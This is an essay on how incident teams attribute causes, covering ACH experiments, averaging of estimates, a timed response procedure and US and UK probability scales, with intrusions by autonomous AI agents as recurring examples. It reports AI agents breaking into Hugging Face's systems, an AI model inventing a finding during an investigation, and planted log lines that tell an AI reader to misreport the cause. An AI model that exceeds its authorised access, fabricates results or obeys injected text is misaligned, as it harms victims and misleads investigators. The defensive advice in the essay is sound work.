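Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested people on a more complicated problem than those in most earlier experiments, which had used only a few items of evidence. According to Dhami and colleagues' summary of the version published in 2008, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, partly because they showed less of it to begin with. ACH did not make people more willing to switch hypotheses.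 The experiment had only 24 participants in four groups of about six, so none of these results is very reliable.

Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario. According to Karvetski and Mandel, she found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor serial position effects, in which the order of evidence changes the judgment. Order matters in attribution because someone usually names a cause before the logs are available, as RubyGems' maintainers did when they spoke of an attack. The chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, which pools earlier experiments, concludes that the effects probably depend on how much information people have, what type it is, whether they rely on memory, and whether they must answer for their judgment. An incident team can change some of these conditions, for instance by keeping a shared written list of evidence, and this may reduce the effects more than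 a new technique would.

The layout of the table may matter too. One experiment gave 161 staff and students at a UK university problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, each already marked as consistent or inconsistent. In one problem, people who counted only the supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, and people who considered the contrary evidence would choose the other. Most of those who saw Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses across the top, counted only the supporting evidence, as did most of those who read the evidence as paragraphs. Most of those who saw the hypotheses down the side considered the contrary evidence, perhaps because reading along a row takes in everything about one hypothesis. The participants were about 20 years old on average and not analysts, but swapping a table's rows and columns is easy.

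It's also unclear how many analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to correct. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems, 66 percent weighed the evidence on both sides and only 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence. The other 15 percent, nine people, relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. Only three of those nine changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with 98 percent of those who weighed both sides. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result gives no reason to prefer Heuer's rule.

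ACH made little difference among law students either. In a test with 191 students, those who had learned ACH and those who had only read about bias were equally willing to look for evidence that might clear a suspect. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table.

### What did improve accuracy

The man in the tribe problem belonged to exactly one of four tribes, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. They added up to 177 percent on average in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other group. But when the same analysts were asked whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their answers added up to 95 percent in one group and 98 percent in the other. People who judge several possibilities one at a time seem to find some support for each and forget that raising one probability means lowering another.

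Coherentization corrects a person's probabilities by replacing them with the closest set that adds up to 100 percent. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, the total is 120, and taking 5 points from each leaves 15, 25, 35 and 25. Mandel and colleagues found that this cut the average error from 23 points to 15. It helped the ACH group more, because their totals were further from 100, and afterwards the two groups were almost equally accurate. Dividing each number by the total, which anyone can do on a phone, worked slightly better and left an error of 13 points.

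The second correction was to average the analysts' corrected probabilities. The average of all 50 was off by 9 points, 61 percent less than the original error. Most of the gain came from the first few analysts. Adding a second and then a third improved accuracy, but adding a fourth or fifth brought no significant improvement. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities added up better didn't help either.

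These gains are partly mechanical. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because the average drifts towards 25 percent for each tribe, which was not a bad answer to this problem. An analyst who answered 25 percent for all four tribes would have been about 13 points out, as good as the typical analyst after the better correction. Someone who copied the base rates from the briefing would have been just under 10 points out, almost as good as all 50 analysts together. But larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, which didn't happen with random numbers, so the analysts' judgments did contain some information that individual errors had hidden.

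Karvetski and colleagues found that groups' average probability estimates were more accurate when members gave their estimates before using ACH than after, and the gap widened as the groups grew. The participants were mock analysts, but if the result holds for real ones, team members should write down their individual estimates before anyone fills in an ACH table.

Teaching can also help. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts problems before and after a short lesson in laying out information as a tree of cases, much like the table of 100,000 imaginary incidents in the worked example on base rates. The share who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53 percent before the lesson to 83 percent after it. The second set of problems came immediately after the lesson, so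 the experiment doesn't show whether analysts would remember the method months later, during an incident at night.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly about forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) argues that better forecasters, psychological interventions, statistical algorithms and finer probability scales all make forecasts of world events more accurate. The US intelligence agencies have run a classified prediction market, in which analysts bet on events and see the pooled estimate. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from ordinary analysis. Mandel (2019) favors such methods but advised readers to be somewhat skeptical of that comparison. Forecasters also find out whether they were right, because the event either happens or doesn't, whereas investigators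 may never learn what caused an incident.

### The dispute over what the techniques are for

Seven published articles describe six experiments on ACH, which show little or no benefit to judgment from the technique as a whole. The articles aren't fully independent, because Mandel is an author of several, including both about the 50 UK analysts. He has criticized intelligence agencies' training for years, and *Correcting Judgment Correctives in Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that agencies need to fix their methods for improving judgment. But Whitesmith and the experimenters who tested law students also found no benefit. Coulthart's 2017 review concluded that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the tests behind it were small or lacked proper comparison groups.

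Critics of the experiments usually begin by objecting that real analysts don't get exact percentages, a complete list of hypotheses and a prisoner who has been given truth serum. Mandel and colleagues agree that the problem was artificial, but see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. That is a fair answer about weighing evidence, and the graffiti cases support it. It is a weaker answer about thinking of hypotheses, because the analysts were given those in the briefing.

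A reader commenting on the web annotation site Hypothesis suggests, more generously, that Heuer's work may already have reduced confirmation bias among analysts, leaving little for ACH to improve. This would fit the Dutch results and the tables that untrained British analysts drew on their own. It is only a guess, but if it is right, agencies can worry less about the bias and spend the training time on base rates.

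Other defenders say the techniques matter less for accuracy than for making reasoning visible, helping colleagues disagree without quarreling, and leaving a record that someone can review later. The experiments have tested some of these benefits. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table, so a reviewer who relied on the table would have misunderstood them. But Dhami and colleagues could check whether conclusions matched the written reasoning for every ACH analyst, and for only 16 of the 25 untrained ones, because the rest had not written down enough. The ACH group was also far more likely to test its assumptions, and 18 of its 25 members named at least one future event or observation that could affect their conclusion. These practices help an official who has to revisit a decision the next morning.

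There is weaker support for Heuer's claim that a shared table helps teams by showing colleagues exactly where they disagree and making the argument less personal. In a 2008 experiment, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH, and confirmation bias persisted in all of them, most strongly in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it. In another test, with 20 students, adding explicit premises and critical questions to ACH made people state their assumptions more clearly and reason more repeatably than with ACH alone. None of these experiments tested whether a table makes a junior analyst more willing to contradict a senior one or helps reviewers catch more errors.

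Structured techniques take up analysts' time, although Mandel and Dhami, who have worked with the people who teach them, often met the attitude that analysts have nothing to lose by using them. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that attending to the steps may also leave analysts, especially the best ones, with less attention for the problem. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

### How far the results apply to incidents

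In the tribe problem, the rarest hypothesis, Acanda, fitted the man's features slightly better than any other, and only the base rates showed that he probably belonged to a different tribe. Autonomous AI is likely to be in the same position in many incidents, because it is rare and fits almost any strange, fast and apparently pointless activity. In the worked example on base rates, the first analyst put the probability of autonomous AI at 28 percent after two clues. If a fault, a human attacker and autonomous AI had started with equal chances, the same clues would have put it at 86 percent.

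Judging the cause of a real incident is harder than the experimental task. The most common tribe in the experiment was only nine times as common as the rarest, whereas in the worked example faults were 85 times as common as autonomous AI before any evidence was considered. The analysts also knew the tribes' exact shares, but nobody has a reliable base rate for autonomous AI.

Rescaling probabilities to add up to 100 percent could be especially useful in an incident, where different specialists tend to assess different causes. Suppose a network engineer puts the chance of a fault at 40 percent, a security analyst puts a human attacker at 60 percent, and an AI researcher puts autonomous AI at 50 percent. These add up to 150 percent, so dividing each by 1.5 gives 27, 40 and 33 percent. The rescaled figures add no information, but the official can now compare them. It would be better still if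 each specialist estimated all three causes, because then the team could average the answers.

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not those that everyone shares, such as the early assumption that a person was behind the RubyGems and Hugging Face intrusions. The experiments provide little evidence about that kind of failure, because the experimenters usually supplied the hypotheses. Two tests on 27 junior engineers did count how many hypotheses people thought of, but those who used ACH didn't consistently do better than those who used two other techniques. The evidence for listing the hypotheses therefore still comes from incidents like the two intrusions.

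In the experiments, ACH did best at sorting clues and worst at the final count. This supports using the table only to sort the clues and estimating the probabilities from base rates and likelihood ratios, though none of these experiments tested that combination. The Bayesian method that Karvetski and colleagues tried was no more accurate than ACH, so the analyst would still be wise to ask two colleagues for their own estimates before showing them the result.

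## Doing the analysis in hours instead of weeks

An analyst on duty when an incident begins has no time for most of what the handbooks describe. Structured techniques are partly meant to take time, and the director of Australia's National Intelligence Academy, writing for the APS Academy, which trains Australian civil servants, calls them tools for "slowing down". An emergency procedure therefore has to schedule the slow parts before an incident and leave only the steps that help within hours for the incident itself.

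### What haste does to a judgment

An analyst in a hurry is likely to consider few explanations, hold on to the first one, and stop looking once it seems to fit. Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* describes the second error, anchoring, in which analysts cling to their initial estimates even when new evidence emerges. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a US Defense Intelligence Agency training manual, warns that any delay in checking a source lets bias form before the check.

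These claims rest on professional experience. The experiments on ACH compared techniques rather than deadlines, so they can't show how much accuracy an analyst loses by taking an hour instead of a week.

Analysts make the same errors without a deadline. *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide* (Dhami and Careless, 2021) cites earlier research showing that analysts don't routinely work through their tasks in a logical order. The misjudgment of Iraq's weapons developed over years. A deadline mainly removes chances to notice an error before somebody acts on it.

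More time alone might not have helped Hugging Face, because it had to compare evidence with OpenAI to learn whose agents had broken in. In the first hours, a team should therefore spend more effort on getting new evidence than on debating what it already has.

### A procedure for 1, 6 and 24 hours

The table sets out a shortened procedure and the support for each step. The three times are round numbers chosen to roughly match a first alert, the end of a shift and a daily report.

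| When | Step | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | List the hypotheses | Official guidance, and the 2026 incidents |
| Beforehand | Prepare a one-page sheet of base rates | Experiments show that analysts neglect base rates; the sheet is common sense |
| Hour 1 | Word the question neutrally and check sources | Official guidance |
| Hour 1 | Average separate estimates from three people | Experiments |
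| Hour 1 | Ask the most discriminating questions | Common sense, using Heuer's idea of diagnostic evidence |
| Hour 6 | Sort the clues in a small table | Official guidance, and some experimental support |
| Hour 6 | Have one person argue for the least favored cause | Official guidance, little tested |
| Hour 24 | Make a fresh estimate and explain any change | Official guidance; the time limit is common sense |

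Official guidance is weaker support for structured techniques than it sounds, because RAND, a US research organization, found that the intelligence agencies strongly promoted them but had made little effort to assess whether they improve analysis.

#### Before an incident

Analysts should write the list of hypotheses before an incident, because few teams could spare the time to make a good one during it. The College of Policing's *Analytical techniques*, guidance for UK police, allows about an hour for a brainstorming session in which six to eight people write down their ideas alone before discussing them.

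The list of possible causes has to include a fault. Herbert Lin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, a US think tank, points out that attribution doesn't usually cover errant behavior without foul play, so a form borrowed from a cyber team may list only hostile groups. The list should also have a line for "something else", and someone should update it whenever a company discloses a new kind of case. For example, a list written in April 2026 would probably have left out an AI company's escaped test.

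The base-rate sheet gives starting percentages for an outage, an intrusion and odd automated behavior, with the date of the figures. For autonomous AI it should give a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. The experiment with the four tribes showed that giving analysts the figures is not enough, so the incident form should also make them write down their starting percentages before they list any evidence. This step was not tested in the experiment, but it takes only about a minute.

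#### The first hour

The analyst begins by checking the wording of the question. The Defense Intelligence Agency says that this takes 5 to 10 minutes with practice, and gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a question that assumes its answer. "Who attacked the hospital?" similarly assumes that there was an attack, while "What made the appointment system stop?" leaves every cause open.

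The analyst should check each source when first reading its report, and judge the source separately from the information. According to the manual, an excellent source can pass on low-quality third-hand information. For example, a server log may be a very good source for the time of a login but no source for who intended it.

Three people then write down a percentage for each cause, alone, making sure that their figures add up to 100. Suppose that they give these answers:

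| | Fault | Human attacker | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Second analyst | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Third analyst | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Most of the gain from averaging estimates comes from the first two or three people, so a fourth isn't needed. An analyst on duty alone can phone two colleagues, provided the analyst describes the evidence without revealing which cause they favor. The range of estimates is also worth reporting, because an official who sees estimates of 5 to 15 percent for autonomous AI knows that nobody on the team thinks it the most likely cause.

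The team then sends out its questions and issues a provisional judgment, marked with the time of its next revision. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current version of ICD 203, supports issuing a judgment this early. It tells analysts to deliver in time for the reader to act and not to avoid difficult judgments just to lower the risk of being wrong. It also says that agencies should apply the standards in a way that suits the time available, so a one-hour judgment may be a single page. The page should still name the biggest gaps in the evidence, as the common analytical standards from the UK government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) also require.

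#### By the sixth hour

Some answers and a first reading of the logs should have arrived by now, and one analyst can put them in a table. The College of Policing says that a single person can do ACH fairly quickly at an early stage, but that applying it to a long-standing problem is laborious. The College's guidance, like the UK's Defence Intelligence manual, has analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis. It refers readers to *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, the Ministry of Defence's handbook of short techniques, for fuller instructions. The analyst should use the table only to sort the clues, which is what ACH did best in experiments.

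The same police guidance describes a key assumptions check, which a team can do in a few minutes. The team lists everything it has to believe for its leading explanation to hold, then asks whether the explanation would survive if each item were false. On July 16, Hugging Face's list would have included "somebody wanted to attack us".

One member of the team then argues for the cause with the lowest average, a form of devil's advocacy, which is one of the techniques in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. An argument that everyone expects to reject is of little use, so the advocate should have to name one thing the team would find if that cause were true, and where to look for it. In the table for July 16, a fault had the most marks against it. Someone told to defend it might have suggested that a legitimate security test had gone astray, which was close to what had happened, and asked which companies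 were running one.

A persuasive advocate may also lead the team to give an unlikely cause a higher probability than the evidence justifies. The team can guard against this by changing its percentages only when someone finds what the advocate predicted.

#### After a day

At 24 hours the team repeats the estimates. Gustafson's warning about anchoring suggests including at least one person who has not seen the earlier figures and works only from the list of evidence, perhaps someone from the next shift. If that person's answer is far from the team's, the team may have been defending its first judgment.

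ODNI requires daily crisis reports to note any change in a judgment, and asks analysts to make clear whether new information or different reasoning caused it. If the estimated probability of autonomous AI rises from 10 to 60 percent because a developer recognized its own server, an official has good reason to trust the new figure more than the old one, but has reason to ask about the analysts' reasoning if the same change followed only a night's discussion.

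The team should report some findings without waiting for the next scheduled update. ODNI asks analysts to identify indicators that would alter a judgment if detected. In the first hour, the team can write down two or three, such as a match with a developer's records or a recovered message in which a person gives orders, and promise to report within minutes of finding one.

### Which question to ask first

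The US Congressional Research Service's report *Cybersecurity* describes the order in which investigators usually work on a cyberattack. They start with the event, including the intruder's methods and any malware. They then look for the infrastructure behind it, such as the servers that sent commands, and combine these findings with outside reports and what government and industry know about the attacker's intent.

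This order suits a search for the group responsible. It is less suitable for deciding whether any person was responsible, because methods and malware reveal little about that. Infrastructure and intent separate the two better, so a team with one hour should start there. It also needs a quick test for a fault. Four questions cover most of this:

- Did anything change just beforehand, and does undoing the change stop the trouble?
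- Do the server names, accounts or access keys in the logs belong to an AI company?
- What did the intruder open or copy, and who would want it?
- Is there any trace of a person giving orders, such as a message or an exposed control panel?

Before undoing a change or closing an account, the team should copy the logs and the affected machines. Copying them doesn't identify the cause, but restoring an older version can wipe the evidence needed to do so.

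#### Comparing questions by what they yield per hour

A team can order its questions by how much it expects to learn from each one and how long the answer takes to get. The comparison below uses invented numbers. It starts from the first analyst's result in the worked example on base rates, which was 6 percent for a fault, 66 percent for a human attacker and 28 percent for autonomous AI.

Analysts could ask the large AI developers whether the accounts and server names in the logs are theirs. Suppose this takes an hour and that, if autonomous AI is the cause, a developer says yes only half the time, because the agents may belong to somebody else or the developer may not recognize them. Suppose also that if the cause is a human attacker or a fault, a developer says yes 1 percent of the time, for instance because a criminal had first broken into that developer's systems.

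| | Fault | Human attacker | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 6% | 66% | 28% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| After a "yes" | under 1% | 4% | 95% |
| After a "no" | 7% | 77% | 16% |

Without the answer, an analyst who names the leading cause is right in 66 of 100 such incidents. An analyst who has the answer names autonomous AI if it is yes, and is right in 14 incidents, or a human attacker if it is no, and is right in 65. The total is 79, so one hour's work adds 13 correct judgments per 100 incidents.

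The other option is to reconstruct the whole intrusion from the logs. If this takes 48 hours and gives the right cause 90 percent of the time, which is a generous assumption, the analyst is right in 90 of the 100 incidents. The gain of 24 is larger, but it comes to only half an incident per hour. Asking the developers would still be the better first step even if they recognized their own agents in only one case in twenty.

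This simple count has a flaw. An answer that raised autonomous AI from 28 to 45 percent would score nothing if a human attacker remained the leading cause, although an official would certainly want to know. Information theory avoids this by measuring uncertainty over all the causes:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each cause, and H is the uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected information from a question is H before asking minus the average H afterwards, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. In this example H starts at 1.15 bits. Asking the developers takes one hour and should remove 0.26 bits on average, while the reconstruction takes 48 hours and should remove 0.72 bits. The order is the same, and a team in a real incident could reach it by rough estimate.

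Some tasks also involve more waiting than work. Writing to a developer takes ten minutes, and the team can start on the logs while it waits for a reply. The ranking matters most when the same person would have to do both tasks.

#### Wording the question to a developer

A developer can honestly give the wrong answer to a broad question. If anyone had asked OpenAI on July 17 whether its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it would probably have said no, because its staff saw no connection until July 20. But they could have looked up whether a particular server name was OpenAI's. A victim should therefore send server names, account identifiers and times, and ask for a yes or no on each.

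A developer also has an interest in the answer. A yes is an admission and should be believed. The developer loses nothing by saying no, and that answer lowers the probability of autonomous AI only to 16 percent in the example, even if everyone answers honestly. The developer may instead reply that the account belongs to a customer. This makes a human attacker more likely, but the customer may have given an agent an ordinary task, as in the Australian Medicare case, so the next question is what the task was.

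### Using AI to read the logs

Faster log analysis changes this ranking. If AI tools cut the 48 hours in the example to six, the reconstruction would gain four incidents per hour. Asking the developers would still come first, but the full timeline would be ready by the first revision instead of two days later.

The best documented case is Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion. Staff noticed the intrusion when the company's detection system, which already used language models to sort security alerts, linked several together. They then ran AI agents over the full log to rebuild the timeline, list the intruder's technical traces and work out which credentials the intruder had touched.

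The claim that the analysis took hours instead of days comes from Hugging Face itself, which has reason to speak well of AI tools. Nobody did the same job by hand for comparison. Two of the credentials that Hugging Face had identified as stolen also turned up among the files of OpenAI's agents, which gives some outside support for the quality of the work.

Hugging Face first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and code. Any team could meet the same obstacle. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, but it advises defenders to test such a model and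 have it ready before an incident.

Government decisions could make that advice impossible to follow. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, which might have removed the tool that Hugging Face fell back on. An emergency order that stopped all AI systems would also leave investigators without such tools unless it exempted them. A small organization may also be unable to afford the hardware to run a large model.

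A one-hour analysis procedure is of little use if nobody sees the alert until after the weekend. Since the intrusion, which ran over a weekend, Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### When an AI system is also a suspect

An investigator who uses AI to find out whether AI caused an incident takes some risks that other software doesn't pose. The most obvious is that the tool may be a copy of the model under investigation. If the commercial models had accepted Hugging Face's logs, Hugging Face might have sent its evidence to the developer whose agents were responsible. That would have been useful, because the developer might have recognized its own server, but in another case it could warn a developer that wants to hide its part.

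The logs can also contain text written to mislead the model that reads them. An intruder can use the decoy server's trick against the investigators by leaving a line in a log that tells any AI reader to report a routine software failure. A model might follow that instruction, though a person would find it strange.

Unintentional errors are probably more common. A model reading logs can invent a finding, as Claude did during the GTG-1002 campaign. A model also tends to accept the assumptions in the wording of its instructions. Hugging Face described its material as the "attacker action log". If its staff also gave the agents that label, the agents started with the assumption that later proved wrong.

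Running the same model five times does not make up for this, because all five runs are likely to make the same errors. Two models from different developers are better, though they have probably learned from many of the same accounts of human hackers.

A few precautions take little time. The team can run the model on a copy of the logs, on a machine that has no network connection and cannot change the originals. It can remove words like "attacker" from the instructions and require the model to cite the record behind every claim. A person then reads the records behind the two or three findings the judgment depends on, which takes minutes even when the full log has 17,000 entries. These precautions are common sense, and they don't help if the intruder altered the logs before anyone copied them.

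It is safest to have the model build the timeline, which is easy to check against the records, and have people judge the cause. A model's opinion that "no human was involved" is harder to check and should not count as one of the three independent estimates, however confident it sounds.

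## Probability and confidence in the US intelligence standard

After a team averages its estimates, it has to put the result into words. US intelligence analysts do this under ICD 203, stating probability and confidence separately. ODNI attached percentages to the words for probability but did not define the levels of confidence.

### Seven bands of probability

An analyst who states a probability must take the word from one of two sets:

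| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one of the two sets of probability terms, and those who mix them must add a note that the corresponding terms mean the same thing. The directive does not forbid analysts from printing the percentage beside the term.

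The words work best for a yes-or-no question, but attribution usually has at least three possible answers. Suppose a team gives a human attacker 40 percent, a fault 35 percent and autonomous AI 25 percent. By the table, all three causes are "unlikely", and an official who hears only that may wonder whether there is some other, more likely cause. The team should add that a human attacker is the most likely of the three.

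An official can also use the bands to check a report. If the report calls one cause likely and the other two unlikely, the bands for those words start at 55, 20 and 20 percent, which add up to 95. All three words can be right only if each figure is near the bottom of its band. More often, one of the two unlikely causes should have been called "very unlikely".

Some of the bands are wide. If a developer's partial answer raised the probability of autonomous AI from 21 to 44 percent, the word would still be "unlikely", although the official would want to know about the change. Giving the number as well as the word solves this problem. It does not resolve disagreements like the one in the worked example on base rates, where two analysts reached 28 and 73 percent from the same clues and would have to write "unlikely" and "likely".

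### Confidence and the other requirements

Under ICD 203, an analyst's confidence may rest on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic that connects them to the judgment, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The analyst has to explain what causes the uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and how it affects the judgment.

Analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "low confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. According to the research paper on confidence levels that ODNI released in 2024, confusing statements of confidence had frustrated senior readers. In response, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts in 2013 to state probability and confidence separately in the President's Daily Brief and in the papers of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates. The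 2015 version of the directive extended the rule to all the agencies.

The directive doesn't require analysts to use the three confidence levels. An analyst may instead write "this judgment rests on one company's logs, which nobody else has checked", which satisfies the duty to explain and is harder to misunderstand.

Several other requirements matter for attribution:

- Analysts must identify and assess plausible alternatives. ODNI considers this particularly important when an unlikely event could have a high impact, so a team that puts autonomous AI at 5 percent should still discuss it.
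- They should state an assumption openly if the argument depends on it, and explain what follows if it is wrong.
- The duties to name indicators and to explain changes, which the timed procedure already uses, go a little further. Analysts should also name indicators that would change the probability of an alternative, and say when a judgment is their first on a topic.
- They should bring significant disagreements, for instance between two agencies, to the reader's attention.

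The directive covers the intelligence agencies and exempts purely law enforcement information, so neither detectives investigating a break-in nor an AI company has to follow it. Anthropic was therefore free to leave out most of its grounds when it announced "high confidence" that a state had sponsored GTG-1002. Governments often leave out their grounds in public too. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that states gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances when they publicly blamed somebody for a cyber operation.

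### Changes from 2007 to 2026

ODNI issued the first ICD 203 on June 21, 2007, and James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current version on January 2, 2015. Later amendments have been technical. One made the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure, independent of other offices. Another requires every agency to train its analysts in the standards each year, as Congress ordered in a December 2022 law.

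The DoD Inspector General (2023) found that four military organizations did not train their new analysts in ICD 203 during the COVID-19 pandemic. One was US Cyber Command, which the government might well consult about an intrusion by AI agents.

Congress returned to the subject in December 2025. The intelligence act for fiscal year 2026, as published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), has a section on an annual survey of analytic objectivity and another on training in the standards. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51*, which explains the bill behind the act, the second section ensures that the training covers how to avoid political bias. Neither section deals with how analysts word their judgments.

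The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a pending bill reported in May, would make a bigger change by writing most of the standards into law. Agencies could add to them but not contradict them. Analysts would still have to give both likelihood and confidence, using ICD 203's words for probability. But the bill doesn't define the levels of confidence and omits the rule that likelihood and confidence go in separate sentences. It would also require a section on sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives in every report that draws on several kinds of intelligence, except those under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief. Many first-hour judgments would be exempt.

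The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, though the House intelligence committee had approved its own version, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The previous year's intelligence act passed as part of the annual defense bill, but this year's defense bill has an uncertain future, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The 2015 directive still stands, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* listed no replacement in July.

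It is hard to tell how well analysts follow the standards. Evaluators grade finished reports against most of the standards on a scale from poor to excellent. Van Gelder, a member of a research project that tested the scale, reports that individual raters agreed poorly with one another, while the combined ratings of three people working independently were reasonably consistent. Raters also said that the scale encouraged box-ticking. A report could therefore score well for mentioning confidence in the right place, even if the stated level of confidence was wrong.

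### What low, moderate and high mean

The National Intelligence Council filled the gap for its own papers with a text box headed "What We Mean When We Say". Its usual criteria, for example in its 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program, come to this:

- High confidence means that the information is of high quality, or that the nature of the question allows a solid judgment. The judgment can still be wrong.
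- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level.
- Low confidence means that the information is of doubtful credibility, that it is too fragmentary or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or that the analysts have significant concerns about the sources.

Private companies use similar definitions. *Confidence assessment*, from the security company Sophos, defines moderate confidence in almost the same words. High confidence requires several consistent sources, few gaps, few assumptions and a low potential for deception.

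ODNI's paper, written by staff of the National Intelligence University, used information up to April 2019. It found that most agencies had adopted the three confidence levels and put the quality of the sources first. Some agencies also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or how likely deception was.

On July 16, for example, the judgment that an AI agent system had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion rested on more than 17,000 events that the victim itself had recorded. An agency that looked mainly at the quality of the source might have assigned this judgment high confidence. One that insisted on corroboration would have assigned it moderate confidence, because all the records came from one company. Neither would have been wrong, since there was no common rule for assigning confidence, but an official who received both reports might have thought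 that the agencies disagreed about the intrusion.

The paper also describes an apparent default to "moderate" in most reports. It gives no count, so this is only an impression, but a plausible one. Analysts may fear that nobody will act on a report if they write "low", and writing "high" puts them at greater risk of embarrassment. If they usually write "moderate" whatever the evidence, the official learns nothing from it.

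Readers were also confused, and had asked about reports that put likelihood and confidence in one sentence. According to the paper, the move to separate sentences in 2015 didn't end the confusion, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. In the paper's view, wording is only part of the problem, because the same things that make an analyst sure of a probability, such as good sources, also raise the probability. The next section covers experiments on how people interpret the terms.

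In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using two scales, a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter for confidence in the source material, but it dropped the experiment. The letters would probably have kept readers from mistaking confidence for probability.

The authors set out four options. The agencies could reinforce the confidence levels by agreeing on one definition and testing it before adopting it. They could refine the concept, which came from statistics and may not suit written judgments. They could also replace the levels or do nothing. The authors ask readers for their views instead of choosing an option, but they open by calling for serious thought about refining or replacing the levels, and they doubt that better guidance would be enough.

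An incident team can't wait for the agencies to settle this, but it can write its own definitions on the incident form beforehand and always give the reason for its confidence level. An official who has never read a definition can still use "Low confidence, because we have not seen the AI agent's instructions", and can see from it which missing document would help most.

### Can a judgment be almost certain and low in confidence?

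Simple arithmetic supports the paper's claim that an analyst cannot sensibly call Sylvania's invasion of Freedonia almost certain with low confidence. An analyst's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely they are to end up holding each one. If that average were lower, the analyst should already have lowered the estimate.

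Let p be the present probability and q the chance that new information will bring it down to 50 percent or less. Even if the other outcomes all lead to complete certainty, the average can't exceed 0.5 × q + 1 × (1 − q), which is 1 − q/2. So p is at most 1 − q/2, and therefore:

q ≤ 2 × (1 − p)

An analyst who puts a judgment at 95 percent, the bottom of the "almost certain" range, can expect at most a 10 percent chance of such a reversal. At 60 percent, the chance can be as high as 80 percent. An analyst who thinks the next few hours could easily overturn a judgment can therefore call it "likely" but not "almost certain".

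This assumes that low confidence means a good chance of a large change. If it only means that the analyst has few sources on the particular event, the combination can make sense. Suppose an official asks whether autonomous AI caused an outage, and the team knows only that the outage happened. The team's base-rate sheet lists autonomous AI at 1 to 5 percent, which falls entirely in the "almost no chance" band. The team can reasonably use those words without any evidence about this outage, but an agency that rates only the sourcing would have to attach low confidence.

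ICD 203 lets analysts count their understanding of the topic toward their confidence, and that includes knowing what usually causes outages. On that reading, the confidence should be higher than low, and the statement is no longer odd. The paper's rule is therefore right for Sylvania, where near-certainty about an invasion tomorrow would need strong evidence of one, but it is less safe for judgments that rest on a base rate.

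An official who hears a high probability stated with low confidence should ask why the analyst thinks the judgment is so likely before asking for a revision. An analyst relying on a base rate should say so and may raise the confidence, but one relying on a single log entry has to lower the probability.

### The UK scales

UK analysts use PHIA's probability yardstick, which also has seven bands:

| UK term | Approximate probability | US term for that range |
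|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | Almost no chance |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Unlikely, or roughly even chance |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain |

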